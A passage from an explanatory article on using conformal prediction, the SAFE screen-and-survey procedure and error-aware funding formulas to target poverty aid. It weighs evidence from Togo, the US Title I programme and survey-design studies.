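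1. The model estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of each neighbourhood's likely score, which serve as its lower and upper bounds.
2. The software takes the poor neighbourhoods in a held-out calibration set and measures how far each one's lower bound lies above the poverty line (a negative number if it lies below).
3. It sorts these n distances and subtracts the one with rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, from every neighbourhood's lower bound. If the corrected bound is still above the line, it clears the neighbourhood.
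4. It corrects the upper bounds in the same way, using the calibration neighbourhoods that are not poor and that step 3 did not clear. If a corrected upper bound is below the line, it flags the neighbourhood as poor.
5. Every other neighbourhood is undecided.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires new neighbourhoods to resemble those in the calibration set. The table shows the results for a poverty line of 20 on the 100-point asset index.

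| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly cleared | Other neighbourhoods wrongly flagged | Neighbourhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Standard conformal intervals are too cautious here because they are designed to contain the exact score. A programme with a cut-off only needs to know whether a neighbourhood is above or below it, and the new method uses its whole 5% error allowance on placing neighbourhoods on the wrong side.

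The caps limit the share mislabelled among all poor neighbourhoods and among all others, not among those the method labels. It mislabelled 5% of all neighbourhoods, or about 7% of those it labelled. The test also used one poverty line for 38 countries, so some cases may have been easy because of differences between richer and poorer countries. A programme within one country could leave more neighbourhoods undecided.

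### Sending surveyors to the undecided places

Pettersson and colleagues extend the method into a procedure for allocating aid, which they call SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control). The programme first sets the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss. SAFE refuses the neighbourhoods that it can clear within that limit, pays those that are confidently below the line and sends surveyors to the rest. To decide how confident it must be before paying without a survey, it tries 101 settings and keeps the one with the largest estimated value of

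aid per recipient neighbourhood = (budget − survey cost × neighbourhoods surveyed) / neighbourhoods receiving aid

The researchers simulated this in 17 countries with recent surveys, using a model trained only on other countries. Neighbourhoods in the poorest quarter of each country were eligible. The simulations varied the permitted exclusion rate from zero to 30%, and at every rate SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than any other practical strategy. Some of the rise in aid at higher exclusion rates occurs because fewer neighbourhoods share the budget.

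The size of SAFE's advantage depends heavily on an assumption about cost. In the simulation, a survey costs 100 per neighbourhood and the total budget is also 100 per neighbourhood, so surveying every neighbourhood would use up all the money. If the unit is dollars, the budget is about a third of a dollar per person, since each neighbourhood has about 300 people. The table shows results for a larger budget in a country where a quarter of neighbourhoods are eligible and the programme must not miss any eligible ones.

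| Strategy | Aid per eligible neighbourhood, budget of $100 per neighbourhood | Aid per eligible neighbourhood, budget of $10,000 per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every neighbourhood | $100 | $10,000 |
| Survey every neighbourhood | $0 | $39,600 |
| Perfect knowledge at no cost | $400 | $40,000 |

With the larger budget, surveying everyone delivers 99% of the ideal amount, so even a perfect model could add only 1%. More generally, a survey is worth its cost when

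(1 − chance that the neighbourhood is eligible) × transfer > survey cost

If a survey costs $100, that means surveying only neighbourhoods with less than a 75% chance of being eligible when the transfer is $400, and nearly all neighbourhoods when it is $40,000.

Evidence from Togo suggests that large programmes are in the second situation. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) calculated the cheapest transfers that would reduce a country's poverty rate to 1%. In Togo, transfers based on satellite data alone cost 24% less than paying everyone the same amount, but 18% more than transfers based on household questionnaires. At about $8 per household, the questionnaires would cost an extra $16 million but save $272 million in transfers. SAFE therefore looks most useful for small budgets and for emergencies, when there is no time to survey everyone.

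Two other assumptions matter for thinly sampled groups. The simulation assumes that every neighbourhood costs the same to survey, although remote villages cost more to reach, and that surveys reveal eligibility without error. Pettersson and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE also counts missing a neighbourhood just below the line as no worse than missing a destitute one.

### What a 5% cap allows within a group

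Like marginal coverage, the cap on exclusion applies only on average. Suppose 1,000 neighbourhoods are eligible, 900 of them rural and 100 urban. If the procedure misses 27 of the rural ones (3%) and 23 of the urban ones (23%), it misses 50 in total and meets its 5% cap exactly.

SAFE plausibly harms the urban poor. Pettersson and colleagues mapped its decisions and found that it tended to withhold aid from dense urban centres. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock had argued that poor neighbourhoods in towns look like the rest of the town from above. Nobody appears to have published SAFE's exclusion rates for urban and rural areas separately.

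Calibrating by group would mean doing steps 2 and 3 separately for urban and rural areas. As with a 95% interval, a 5% cap needs at least 19 calibration cases, and here those must be poor urban neighbourhoods. A national survey might have 400 clusters, 160 of them urban. If 100 of the 400 are eligible and a tenth of those are urban, the survey contains only ten poor urban clusters. Finding 19 at that rate would take about 300 urban clusters, nearly twice as many as the survey has.

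Even 19 poor urban clusters would give an unreliable cap, with a 14% chance that the actual exclusion rate is above 10%. With 100 the chance falls to 2%, but finding that many would require sampling 1,600 urban clusters.

With fewer than 19 poor urban clusters, the method cannot rule out any urban neighbourhood, so the programme would have to pay or survey all of them. This is expensive, but it means the programme bears the burden of missing data, rather than the urban poor. Pooling poor urban clusters from neighbouring countries would be cheaper, but the cap would hold only if the model makes similar errors in those countries.

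### Formulas that treat estimates as exact

Many public funding formulas ignore uncertainty. Under Title I, the main US programme of federal aid for schools with poor pupils, funding depends on the Census Bureau's estimates of child poverty in each school district. In January, the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) published estimates for 13,126 districts, to be used to allocate grants for fiscal year 2027. According to All4Ed's *Title I of ESEA*, the programme's original grant goes to districts where as few as 2% of students live in poverty. If a district's true rate is 2.5% and its estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the estimate has a 31% chance of falling below that line.

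Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) estimated how much money such errors misdirect in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*. They drew possible true poverty counts from a bell curve around each published estimate, recalculated the grants and added up what districts lost relative to the official allocation. Existing data error caused much more misallocation than the extra amount caused by adding noise to protect privacy, and it particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

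*Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"* (Cui, Gong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the size of the loss depends on how the errors are modelled. Steed and colleagues' method, which gives a loss of $1.06 billion, centres the possible true counts on the published estimates. Cui and colleagues objected that an unusually high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. They tried two methods that pull the estimates towards a common baseline. One also gave $1.06 billion, but the other gave $2.39 billion. In their 2023 reply, Steed and colleagues called the proposal a valuable improvement. Under all three methods, privacy noise added only 2% to 5% to the loss.

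The errors are large enough that Dewey, Fahle and colleagues used them as one source of chance variation in federal grants when they measured the grants' effect on pupils' learning (*Federal Pandemic Relief and Academic Recovery*, 2024).

Interviewed for Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), Steed and co-author Alessandro Acquisti suggested basing grants on averages over several years. Averaging five years of estimates with independent errors would cut the standard error by more than half, but a district where poverty suddenly rose would wait longer for help. Acquisti cautioned against generalising too far from their results.

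A formula can also replace the cut-off with payments that rise gradually with the poverty rate, so that a small error in a district's estimate changes its payment only slightly. Or it can accept any district whose interval reaches the cut-off. The second rule favours thinly sampled districts, since their intervals are widest, but it also admits some that aren't poor. It works only if the intervals reflect the real uncertainty, because an overconfident model would make them too narrow and exclude districts the rule is meant to include.

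### Where to send extra interviews

Extra interviews can improve the model, the estimate for one place, or the calibration of a group's intervals. Two studies of using them to improve the model seem to conflict.

Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, simulated ways to spend a small additional budget on surveys that covered only some regions of a country. New clusters cost more in regions the surveys had not covered. For consumption in India, the starting sample explained 13% of the variation between places. On one budget, adding clusters in the same regions raised this to 18%, choosing clusters at random from the whole country raised it to 29%, and balancing the sample across states raised it to 33%. Buying as many clusters as possible, which meant the cheapest ones, raised it to only 16%. The results varied considerably between simulations, but spreading interviews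 out usually did better than adding more in regions already surveyed.

In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) predicted consumption from phone records for 4,595 surveyed households in Togo. They simulated collecting the survey in stages, with more interviews in regions where the model was least accurate. This was no more accurate than choosing households at random, either overall or in the worst region.

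The difference probably comes from the starting samples. Soman and colleagues started with households from every region, so extra interviews in a badly predicted region mostly repeated information the model already had. Betti and colleagues started with whole regions missing. If that is right, a programme should survey the places it skipped before adding interviews where it already has some.

Extra interviews improve the estimate for the place where they happen, even when they don't improve the model. In the earlier shrinkage example, a direct estimate with a standard error of 15 points gave a combined estimate with a standard error of 8.3. Sampling four times as many clusters in that district would reduce the combined standard error to 6.0. Randomly sampled interviews within a group also provide the cases needed to calibrate its intervals.

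Collecting more survey data costs little compared with the transfers. Sahoo and colleagues found that in 34 countries, training on 10% less survey data raised the cost of reaching a 1% poverty rate by 1%. If surveys 10% larger than today's saved another 1%, the researchers calculate that the world would save about $3 billion a year in transfers for tens of millions of dollars in data collection.

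### When the alternative is no data

An imperfect poverty map can still be better than what a government would otherwise use. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, found that the kind of satellite map used for Nigeria's cash transfers can improve the choice of places to help.

Togo's Novissi programme shows how much a model can improve the targeting of aid. The government used a satellite map to choose the 100 poorest cantons, then had enough money for 29% of the people there. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* compared ways of choosing those people. The model based on phone records missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Choosing the poorest prefectures would have missed 61%, the poorest cantons 67%, and people at random 70%.

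The model was the best method available, but it still missed more than half of the poorest. These figures leave out people without phones, who could not receive the payments at all. In a simulated national programme, the model missed 50% of the poorest and a score based on household characteristics missed 37%, but that score would have required a registry that Togo did not have.

The gain also depended on recent data. The researchers had surveyed phone users just before the expansion. When they tested a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly cancelled the advantage over choosing by place.

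Where most people are poor, a government that cannot collect such data can instead pay everyone the same amount. Sahoo and colleagues found that in some of the poorest countries, this costs little more than the best targeted transfers. A programme could do the same for a thinly sampled group that is probably mostly poor, and nobody in it would lose aid because of a bad estimate.
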